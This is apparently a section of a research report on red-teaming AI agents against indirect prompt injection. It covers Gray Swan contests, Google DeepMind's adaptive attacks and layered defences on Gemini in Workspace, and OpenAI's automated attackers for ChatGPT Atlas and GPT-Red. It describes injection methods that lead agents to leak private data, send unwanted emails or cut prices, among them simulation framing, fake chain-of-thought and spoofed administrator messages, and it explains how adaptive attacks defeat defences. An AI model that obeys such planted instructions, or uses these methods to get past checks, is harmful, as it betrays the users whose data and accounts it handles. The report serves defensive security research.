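Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model in the contest and two other models. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time against Opus.

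Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the set that broke Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring, along with shared weaknesses among models from the same developer. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%.

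Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how all these models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the attacks come from different scenarios. The attacks that broke Opus come only from scenarios in which Opus failed, and any model may be easy to break in those. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a wider range. Comparing attacks within the same scenarios would separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will measure a success rate near zero and learn very little.

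Some attacks also worked in many scenarios with a few words changed. The most widely successful template presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. It accounted for 63 successful attacks, all by one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

### Whether larger or newer models resisted better

A model's size and general ability were poor predictors of how well it resisted attacks. According to Zou and colleagues, GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to break in the spring contest. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance. Newer models did little better than older ones. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

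In the later contest, models with higher scores on GPQA, the science benchmark mentioned earlier, tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (a correlation of −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Within the Claude family, the largest model did best. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

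Newer models can improve much when developers work on the problem. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because 344 of the attacks were collected after succeeding against it. But even if all 344 worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 37% of the time. The figures suggest a real improvement against these attacks, though contestants had no chance to adapt their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

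### From winning attacks to an ageing benchmark

Both contests turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the spring contest and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would need many more attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

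After the second contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future contests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The organisers published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. Publishing only these attacks limits the danger but makes the public set nearly useless for testing the strongest models. OpenAI has since used scenarios from this contest to test GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

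Developers can train on the attacks they receive. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the organisers hold back some of the attacks so that the benchmark stays useful. Neither contest's paper traces a particular attack through to a change in a model and a retest, so much less is publicly known about repairs here than about repairs to Anthropic's classifiers.

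A benchmark of published attacks becomes less useful once developers train on it. Suppose 40 of 100 published attacks work on a model, the developer trains the next version on all 100, and only two still work. If the same people then write 100 new attacks and 35 succeed, the model has improved by about five percentage points, although the benchmark shows an improvement of 38. Developers can also train on published attacks unintentionally, because the attacks end up in the web pages from which they collect training text.

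Success rates on such a benchmark tend to fall even without training, because the organisers select attacks that succeeded at least once, and some of those succeeded by luck. Many winning attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, so a developer who started from a success rate of 100% could record a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed. The proper starting point is the success rate when the attacks are rerun on the old model.

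Keeping the attacks private slows this ageing. However, a tester who runs private attacks through a developer's service reveals them to the developer, and outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. If a developer gets 30 of the 63 simulation attacks for training and the other 33 stay private, the private set will also contain near copies of the training examples. Holding back whole families of attacks would better test whether the model can resist new kinds of attack.

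The other response is to collect new attacks. Zou and colleagues planned to update their private leaderboard through later contests, and Dziemian and colleagues planned a new round each quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI recommends contests because strong models increasingly resist the known attacks in static tests. But a new round brings different participants and tasks, so its attack success rates are hard to compare with the last round's. Including a few unchanged older models in each round would help, because a change in their rates would show how much the attackers or the scenarios had changed.

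### What a crowd finds and what it misses

Public contests attract people a developer would be unlikely to hire. The most successful participant in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began partly because he found it funny to watch models fail. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. Participants like these have a strong incentive to report failures because they have no stake in a product's release date.

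The organisers are less independent. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal, and Forbes reports that the company trains both on data from its contests. In the rules of its 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan told participants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. The policy may have changed since, or the promise may have covered only that contest. Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic proposed the later contest, advised on its design and had the best-performing model in it. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which protects against bias in their choice of targets but not in the choice of scenarios.

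In the later contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the attempts and successes. Their skills and habits therefore shaped the results, and a weakness outside their experience could easily go unnoticed. Attackers were spread fairly evenly across the models, with between 130 and 160 people attacking most of them. Attacks did not clearly succeed more often against the models that had more attackers.

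HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a contest in September 2025 in which only 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*). The average success rate in such a contest depends heavily on how many easy tasks the organisers include.

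Prize rules affect what people look for. In the spring contest, $131,000 of the $171,800 depended on the number of successes, and breaking a weak model earned as much as breaking a strong one. Each person could count only one success for each model and scenario. This limit stopped people from collecting money repeatedly for the same trick, and anyone who wanted a top place eventually had to try the harder models. But the limit also gave people no reason to look for a second weakness in a scenario they had already beaten. Another $25,800 funded $300 bonuses for the first person to break a model in every scenario of a weekly round. Anthropic, by comparison, offered up to $35,000 for one universal jailbreak. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for examples of over-refusal, which most contests ignore.

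The scenarios were also simplified. In the later contest, attackers had a single turn and could not build up an attack over several messages or plant something in an agent's memory. Attacks on coding agents, whose scenarios came from real work sessions, succeeded least often, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents with mostly simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues think the coding tasks may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the rates for the less realistic scenarios may overstate the risk in real products.

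### The relaunch of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, an indirect prompt injection challenge with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan scheduled new scenarios each week until 2 November.

Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the original Arena dated from a time when most products were chatbots. In the first contest, participants broke some open Chinese models within minutes and usually broke models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to hide text on a website or post an image in a forum, and set up a realistic environment around it. Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do this. The Arena's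 online community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people involved.

Gray Swan had already started weekly practice challenges in June 2025. The new Arena adds a more gradual path for beginners, with training certificates, a chance of paid testing work, and tasks that stay open between contests. This may bring in more people, but participants who learn from the same course may attack in similar ways, which would reduce the variety that makes a crowd useful.

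The new rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. The company also attacks its own simulated environments to check that agents can't escape from them. Models on the public Arena have guardrails on, but vetted participants sometimes test models without them in private arenas, under non-disclosure agreements. If the public guardrails include external filters, the new success rates won't be comparable with those from late 2025, when the organisers switched such filters off.

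## Google's repeated attacks on Gemini in Workspace

Google DeepMind attacks Gemini constantly with its own software, whereas a public contest brings in new attacks for a few weeks at a time. For Workspace, its suite of office products such as Gmail and Docs, Google also turns each new attack into tests, changed settings and training data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, covers the tests on the model, and Google's security posts cover the products.

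### One email and a passport number

Outsiders had found the problem in Workspace before the paper appeared in May 2025. The previous September, Martin and Yeung (2024) reported in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* that hostile emails and documents could distort the assistant's answers.

DeepMind tests whether an attacker can steal private information through the assistant, which can summarise the user's latest emails and send email for the user. Gemini writes the test conversations. In each one, the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of the last email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker's address rather than only summarising the email.

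This threat model is close to the one for the invented email assistant in the first section, but the secret is in the conversation rather than the mailbox, and the assistant can send the message without a confirmation step. The attacker hasn't seen the conversation, so their email has to work whatever the user has been talking about.

The software develops several hostile emails, then tries them on 500 conversations it didn't use during development. The attack success rate is the share of the 500 in which the best email extracts the information, so a rate of 60% means that one email worked on 300 conversations. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked the twelve published defences, let their software write a new attack for each scenario, which is easier. DeepMind's measure is suited to assessing the danger from an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people, but it probably understates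 the danger from someone who studies one victim.

### Three ways to search for a hostile email

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three automated attacks. In the first, Actor Critic, a language model controlled by the attacker writes a hostile email. The assistant returns a score for how likely the attack is to succeed, and the attacker's model uses the score to improve the email. This repeats until an email works.

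Beam Search begins with an email that bluntly asks the assistant to send the private information to the attacker. If the assistant doesn't comply, the software adds random tokens to the end of the email and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens only if the probability rises, so the finished email may end in gibberish.

The third method is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which other researchers designed for jailbreaks. An attacking model writes several versions of an email, drops the weak ones and develops the rest, often using role-play or other invented situations. TAP uses only the assistant's replies. The other two methods need probabilities that few outsiders could obtain, so the TAP results are the most relevant to real attackers.

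Google published results for several generations of Gemini in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash had no special training against these attacks. Actor Critic succeeded against it 68.0% of the time and Beam Search 67.2%. TAP succeeded in 492 of the 500 conversations (98.4%), although it had the least information to work with.

TAP had succeeded less often against the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, 82.2% of the time. Google attributes the difference to more capable models being better at following the elaborate stories that TAP writes. It also attributes some of the lower rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, to lower ability rather than better resistance. A model that can't carry out the attacker's instructions looks safe by this measure. Testers could check for this by having the user openly ask for the same email. If the model often fails at that too, its low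 attack success rate is weak evidence that it is secure.

### Six defences, before and after the attacks adapted

Google DeepMind tried six kinds of defence, some from published research and some of its own (*Advancing Gemini's security safeguards*, 2025). Three change the text the model reads. In-context learning adds worked examples of how to respond to a hostile email. Spotlighting, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, marks the untrusted words. Paraphrasing rewrites the incoming text, which may destroy wording the attacker chose carefully.

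The other three defenses check the model's input or output. A classifier looks for hostile instructions. In self-reflection, the model reviews its own work for signs that something has diverted it. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as a string of random tokens.

These defences significantly lowered the success rate of basic attacks that took no account of them. Even the more successful defences, such as Spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective when the attacks could adapt. Google DeepMind concludes that testing a defence only against static attacks gives a false sense of security.

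*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* supports this with a count that is slightly wrong. It reports that adaptation raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, but its results show 15 increases, one tie and eight decreases. Even the correct count is not strong evidence, and the size of the changes matters more. If adaptation made no difference and each of the 23 cases without a tie were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more increases would occur about 10% of the time. The cases are also related to one another, which weakens the count further.

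An attack can do worse after adapting, probably because each search involves chance and can end with a poor email. A real attacker who found that the new email worked less well would go back to the old one. The fair figure for each defence is therefore the higher of its static and adaptive rates, and the eight decreases reflect failed searches rather than better defences.

A defence may also look good because of the attack chosen to test it. A perplexity filter should catch the gibberish that Beam Search generates, but Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary sentences. A team that tested the filter with Beam Search alone would probably overestimate how well it works.

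### Training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks

Because these defences were unreliable on their own, Google also trained Gemini to ignore instructions planted in emails and do what the user had asked. The attack software produced effective hostile emails for this training, covering many realistic scenarios. Google calls this adversarial training "model hardening", and Gemini 2.5 was the first model family to receive it.

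| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

The figures for Gemini 1.5 are calculated from the differences reported in the paper *Gemini 2.5*. Every attack succeeded less often against the hardened models than against their predecessors of the same size. The paper gives the average reduction for Gemini 2.5 as 47%, but this is a fall in percentage points, so reading it as a relative cut understates the improvement. For example, from a starting rate of 80%, a fall of 47 points leaves 33%, while a cut of 47% would leave about 42%.

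The success rates are still high for a model that handles private email. An attacker who tried all three methods and kept the best email would succeed 53.6% of the time against 2.5 Flash and 63.8% against 2.5 Pro. Averaging the three attacks understates this risk, because real attackers don't have to use their weaker methods. Beam Search now rarely works against 2.5 Flash, for example, but an attacker can still use TAP.

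Google says that Pro is less resilient than Flash and takes this as a sign that greater capability limits what hardening can do. Pro was less resilient to two of the attacks, but TAP succeeded against it much less often than against Flash. With 500 conversations, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the 23-point gap. Chance in the search could explain more of it, since each figure depends on the best email the software happened to find. Repeating every search several times would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

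Two outside tests suggest that the hardening did not go far enough. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario when the model had no other defence, and entrants in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest succeeded against it more often than against any other model. Both tests used different tasks and attacks from Google's. That makes them a useful check, because DeepMind measured resistance to the same kinds of attack software that helped produce the training data.

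Google also commissioned independent groups to attack an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro over several weeks, partly to learn whether indirect injections succeeded more often in some subject areas than others. The groups did not test the released version or any Flash model. *Gemini 2.5* gives no success rates for these attacks.

### The cost to ordinary use

Google DeepMind says that hardening did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. Gemini 2.5 followed instructions better than Gemini 1.5, by 13.6% for Flash and 14.8% for Pro on Google's own measure. But the whole model changed between generations, so improvements elsewhere could have hidden a loss from the security training. Comparing the same model with and without that training would show whether there was one.

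Gemini 2.0 was safer than 1.5, but it refused many harmless requests, and its scores for helpfulness and following instructions fell. For Gemini 2.5, Google therefore used attack software to look for unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones. One set of Gemini models writes the attacks, and another scores the target's replies against written policies. The attacking models use these scores to improve. The software can produce thousands of useful examples an hour. OpenAI went further with its own attacking models and trained them by self-play.

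Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, the rate of unhelpful answers found by the automated attacks fell from 8.1% to 6.6%, but the rate of dangerous content rose slightly, from 25.2% to 26.9%. Both rates were lower in 2.5 Flash than in 1.5 Flash. Software that searches for failures finds far more of them than ordinary users would see, so these figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often Gemini gives dangerous answers in everyday use.

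### From a report to a repair

Workspace protects Gemini in several ways. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that remove hostile content from emails and files, and extra instructions that remind Gemini to keep to the user's task. Other software deletes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses, because just loading one can send private data to an attacker's server. Gemini requires confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and notifies users when it has blocked an attack.

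That notice helps users, but it probably helps attackers too. They can test an attack on their own account, see from the notice that a defence caught it, then change the wording and try again.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google finds new attacks. Its own specialists imitate users and attackers. Automated red-teaming covers more unusual cases than people could. Google also pays outside researchers through a rewards programme and invites some of them to live events where they attack features before release. Finally, staff follow published research, news and social media for new attacks.

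Reports from all four sources go into a central catalogue. For each report, staff reproduce the attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, classify it by technique and harm, and assign it to the people responsible for fixing it. They reproduce the attack because one published against another company's assistant may not work on Gemini, and because they need a working attack to test a fix.

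Suppose an outside researcher reports a weakness of a known type. Hidden text in a shared document makes Gemini include a link in its summary whose address contains private information from the conversation. If the user clicks it, the attacker receives the information. Some possible repairs are much faster than others.

| Repair | What Google has to change | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the link, require confirmation or restrict which tools may follow one another | Settings in a central policy engine | Fast |
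| Improve the instructions given to a model that acts as a defence | The wording, followed by tests | No retraining |
| Teach a classifier to recognise the hidden text | Training data, then the classifier | Needs retraining |
| Teach Gemini to ignore the hidden text | Training data, then Gemini itself | Needs retraining, usually the slowest |

The team would probably start with the link, since a new rule could remove addresses of that form the same day. Gavish calls such changes "point fixes" and says they take effect faster than a new version of a model. But a rule that matches one form of address will miss others. Google's check for suspicious links relies on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, which may not yet list an address that the attacker has just set up.

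A restriction on tools, such as a ban on outside links after Gemini has read a stranger's document, would last longer, but it would also remove links that some users want in their summaries. The team might therefore use the strict rule for a few weeks while it prepares a more selective one.

### One attack becomes many examples

A classifier trained on a single report might learn to recognise only that document, so Google uses a system called Simula to generate variants of each new attack. For the false link, the variants might put the instruction in an email instead of a document, give a different reason for including the link or ask for a different piece of information. Gavish says that the new workflow has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%", but doesn't explain whether this means more examples or faster work. Either way, the figure measures output, and more variants help only if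 they differ in ways that matter to the defence.

Google splits the synthetic examples into a training set and a validation set to test the retrained classifier on examples left out of training. But if variants of the same report end up in both sets, the test has the same weakness as a contest benchmark that contains near copies of the training attacks.

Google could largely avoid this by training on everything in the catalogue up to March and testing on the reports that arrived in April. Such a test resembles the situation Google faces, and it should be easy to run because new reports keep coming in. Gavish does not say how Google divides the reports.

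Another weakness of synthetic data is that all the variants come from one generator. If Simula rarely produces a certain style of deception, both the training set and the test will lack it, and the results will look good anyway. Reports from outsiders are valuable partly because they can include attacks that Simula rarely produces.

Google uses the same examples to revise the wording of the defences that rely on language models, and to train Gemini itself. It also wants to automate more of the process so that it can refresh its classifiers with little human work. That would reduce the time a known attack keeps working, but it would also make mistakes in the catalogue more serious. If someone wrongly labelled a harmless message as an attack, that message could become hundreds of training examples before anyone noticed.

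### What Google measures in the finished product

To test a fix, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products. It runs the complete product twice on the same standard set of files and messages, once with the new defence and once without it. This is better than testing a classifier alone, because even if the classifier can recognise an attack, the product can still leak data through a feature that never sends its text to the classifier. Anthropic had a similar gap when its weapons filters were off for some traffic.

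Because both runs use the same material, any difference in the results should come from the defence. But this comparison can understate the value of overlapping protections. If the link rule and the new classifier both stop every variant of the false link, switching off either one makes no difference. The team might conclude that the classifier was useless, and learn otherwise only when an attacker found a way round the rule. Running the test with neither protection, with each alone and with both would show the overlap.

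The larger problem is that, as Gavish describes it, the test uses a prepared set of synthetic variants, which don't change in response to the new defence. Google DeepMind had warned a year earlier that this kind of test gives a false sense of security. Google does use software that adapts its attacks, but to discover new ones. To measure a repair properly, it would also need to run that software against the repaired product and see how many more attempts a successful attack takes than before. It may already do this, but the published account doesn't include it.

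Google does not publish the success rates from these simulations. Gavish says only that hardening has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring injected instructions. Google also does not report how many weaknesses each of the four sources finds, how long repairs take, how often old attacks start to work again or how many harmless emails the classifiers remove. Google states in its 2025 post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure covers ordinary email threats, not attacks on Gemini.

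Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of success rates by product would show attackers where to begin, but other companies have published rates without giving away the attacks. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed in spring 2026. Anthropic reported that professional red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. Google said that Gemini 3 resisted injections better than earlier models but gave no figure. The results for Gemini 2.5 are for the model alone, so they can't be used to judge how safe Workspace is. The protections around a model can reduce the success rate more than sixtyfold, as Anthropic's did, or do very little.

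Researchers have filled part of the gap for the newer models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that developed its methods against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then used them on other models. Its indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% against GPT-5.2 and 35.9% against GPT-5.4. The most effective ones imitated sources that an agent tends to trust, such as technical documentation, compliance rules and internal memos. Attacks might succeed more often against Gemini if they were developed against it instead of another company's model.

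The 60.0% is much higher than the 16% that Gray Swan's collected attacks achieved against the same model, which shows how much such figures depend on the choice of attacks. Kurakin and colleagues reported better results for Gemini 4 Argon, but these don't describe Workspace either, because they come from the model without its external safeguards.

Google still uses some defences that adaptive attacks weakened in DeepMind's tests. In Workspace Studio, where customers set up automated tasks, Google combines a series of classifiers with a self-reflection check that monitors the prompt, the surrounding material and the output. As with ChatGPT agent's layered safeguards, testing each layer separately can't show how often one well-designed email would get past them all.

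## OpenAI's automated attackers, from ChatGPT Atlas to GPT-Red

OpenAI also attacks its own agents with software, and it has gone further than Google in training models to do this. In December 2025 it described an automated attacker it had built to attack ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Atlas was then two months old, and security researchers had already shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change the agent's behaviour, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more general attacker that it had used to train GPT-5.6.

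### The attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator. The simulator simulates what the Atlas agent would do on encountering the instruction during a task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the instruction, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

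The record is far more useful than a pass or fail. Suppose the agent reads a hostile email, starts to follow it, and stops because the request doesn't seem to come from the user. The attacker can then try to make the request look like the user's. An outsider would see only that the attack had failed, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI is counting on this advantage, and on its computing power, to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

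Reinforcement learning suits the task because a serious attack may require the agent to take many steps, and whether it worked is clear only at the end. OpenAI says its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated red-teaming had produced simpler failures, such as a forbidden phrase or a single unwanted tool call. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

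In the one example OpenAI published, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says elsewhere in the post that its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't say whether the agent asked in this case. The example therefore shows that an email could mislead the agent, but not whether the user could have stopped it.

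OpenAI uses such findings to retrain the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed against it. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a newly trained version. The records of successful attacks also point to weaknesses outside the model, so OpenAI uses them to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions the model reads, and other system-level safeguards. When staff see outsiders using a new technique, they can have the automated attacker imitate it and then strengthen the product against it. This lets OpenAI prepare for attacks that its own software may never have produced.

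The post gives no success rates for the agent before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to web scams and says nobody is likely to solve it completely. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Some outside specialists doubt that this is enough. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that automated red-teaming can catch obvious failures, but that the basic problem will remain until there are clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. This is a fair criticism of retraining, which only makes an agent less likely to obey an attacker, but it applies less to the changes OpenAI makes outside the model. In a post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer knows that some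 customers will mislead the worker, so it limits what the worker can do.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how OpenAI trained its next attacker. A company post with the same main title, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), adds some results. Training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red was trained through self-play, learning at the same time as the models it attacked.

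Each round begins with a task from OpenAI's ordinary training material, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. Software chooses a model to act as the defender, a place to insert the attack, and a goal for the attacker. For instance, a user might ask an agent to find a meeting time in their email and add it to the calendar. The software could pause the agent as it opens an email and let GPT-Red rewrite the body, with the goal of making the agent send a private file to an outside address.

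GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original email. In an attack of this kind, it can change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. It can't change the user's standing instructions or how the email tool works, because a real outsider couldn't either.

GPT-Red then saves a draft of its attack in a file and sends it to the defender. Software puts the draft in the email, runs the agent and returns the result. The result may include a full record of what the agent did, comments from judging models, and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many versions at once, up to a limit on queries. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacking model that revised its attack after each result with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The revising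 model succeeded on more problems, especially when it could make many queries.

After GPT-Red submits a final attack, software and judging models check that it is valid. They may reject text that is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool's output. GPT-Red gets no reward for an invalid attack, such as one that relies on changes a real attacker could not make. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for something trivial, such as a translation.

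If the attack is valid, the software inserts it and lets the defender continue from that point. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the file. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and adds the meeting to the calendar. The rewards are separate, so neither side earns one if the defender ignores the attack but never adds the meeting. This should discourage over-refusal, since a defender can't earn rewards by refusing to read email. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, and the next round begins.

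In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker made crude attempts to override the defender's instructions early in training and developed more elaborate attacks later. These included a class that Wallace and colleagues call "fake chain-of-thought", in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own.

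### Why GPT-Red needed several opponents

In an earlier post on red-teaming, OpenAI says that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by splitting the work into two steps, first using software to generate a wide range of goals and then producing the attacks.

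The problem returned in the first self-play experiments, which used a single defender. The attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, because it kept earning rewards as long as that attack worked. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it looks for each defender's weakness.

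To check this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders that did not change. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not work as well there, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. The test doesn't show how wide a range of attacks it could find, since all nine defenders could share a weakness that it never discovered.

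### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, in which participants hid instructions in content that agents would read. The target was GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

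Part of the difference arose because GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target, GPT-5.1, before submitting one. When Wallace and colleagues had the ordinary GPT-5.5 model write a single attack without this access, it did about as well as the people. With access it did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red, whose special training gave it a further advantage.

It is also unclear exactly what the 13% measures, but it is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks. The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate and says that GPT-Red's attacks replaced ones written by people. The figure can hardly be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because in the original contest people broke even the most resistant model in about a third of the scenarios. If the 13% is an average over individual attacks, OpenAI compared typical attempts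 by people with the final result of an attacker that could revise its work.

Nasr and colleagues' comparison instead favored the human attackers, because it set the best efforts of hundreds of people against one run of a search attack. A fairer test would give a person and a machine the same scenarios, information and number of attempts, and report how many hours the person worked and how much computing power the machine used.

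The contest was not wholly independent of OpenAI either. Three of its staff co-authored the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, and one of them, Xiangyu Qi, also worked on GPT-Red. GPT-Red's developers knew the contest well, though this doesn't mean that the scenarios favoured their system.

A further test, without people, shows more clearly what the special training achieved. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. Both had the same tools, could carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and made three separate runs. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

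People are still better than GPT-Red at some kinds of attack. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that require a conversation with the target, which people find easy, and not yet very good at using images. People also find attacks that it misses. OpenAI sometimes has GPT-Red find variations on an attack that a person invented. This seems a sensible division of work, because GPT-Red's developers say its main strength is persistence in refining an attack once it has found one.

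The fake chain-of-thought attack also shows that outsiders can keep up with GPT-Red. OpenAI presented it as GPT-Red's discovery, but a separate team told MIT Technology Review that it had found a very similar attack at about the same time. The team had been attacking one of OpenAI's open models in a contest that the company launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first described theirs in public, and it has since acknowledged the team's work in the paper. Whoever was first, OpenAI can't expect to keep an attack secret for long if people can find it on an open model.

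### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a product in use, a vending machine in its office. The machine's agent, called Vendy and built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices, tracks stock and orders new products. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it reduced the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

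GPT-Red didn't have complete knowledge of the model or software behind Vendy, so this test was more realistic than most of the others. But it had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, and few outsiders would have both. The attack on the real machine included false details that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

The agent's software already blocked prices below $0.50, but that limit was too low to protect expensive items. A minimum price based on each item's cost would work regardless of how an attacker worded a message, and so would using ordinary software to check the sender's identity. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested in July, but it does not report whether GPT-Red could beat those safeguards.

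### Why OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 differ so much

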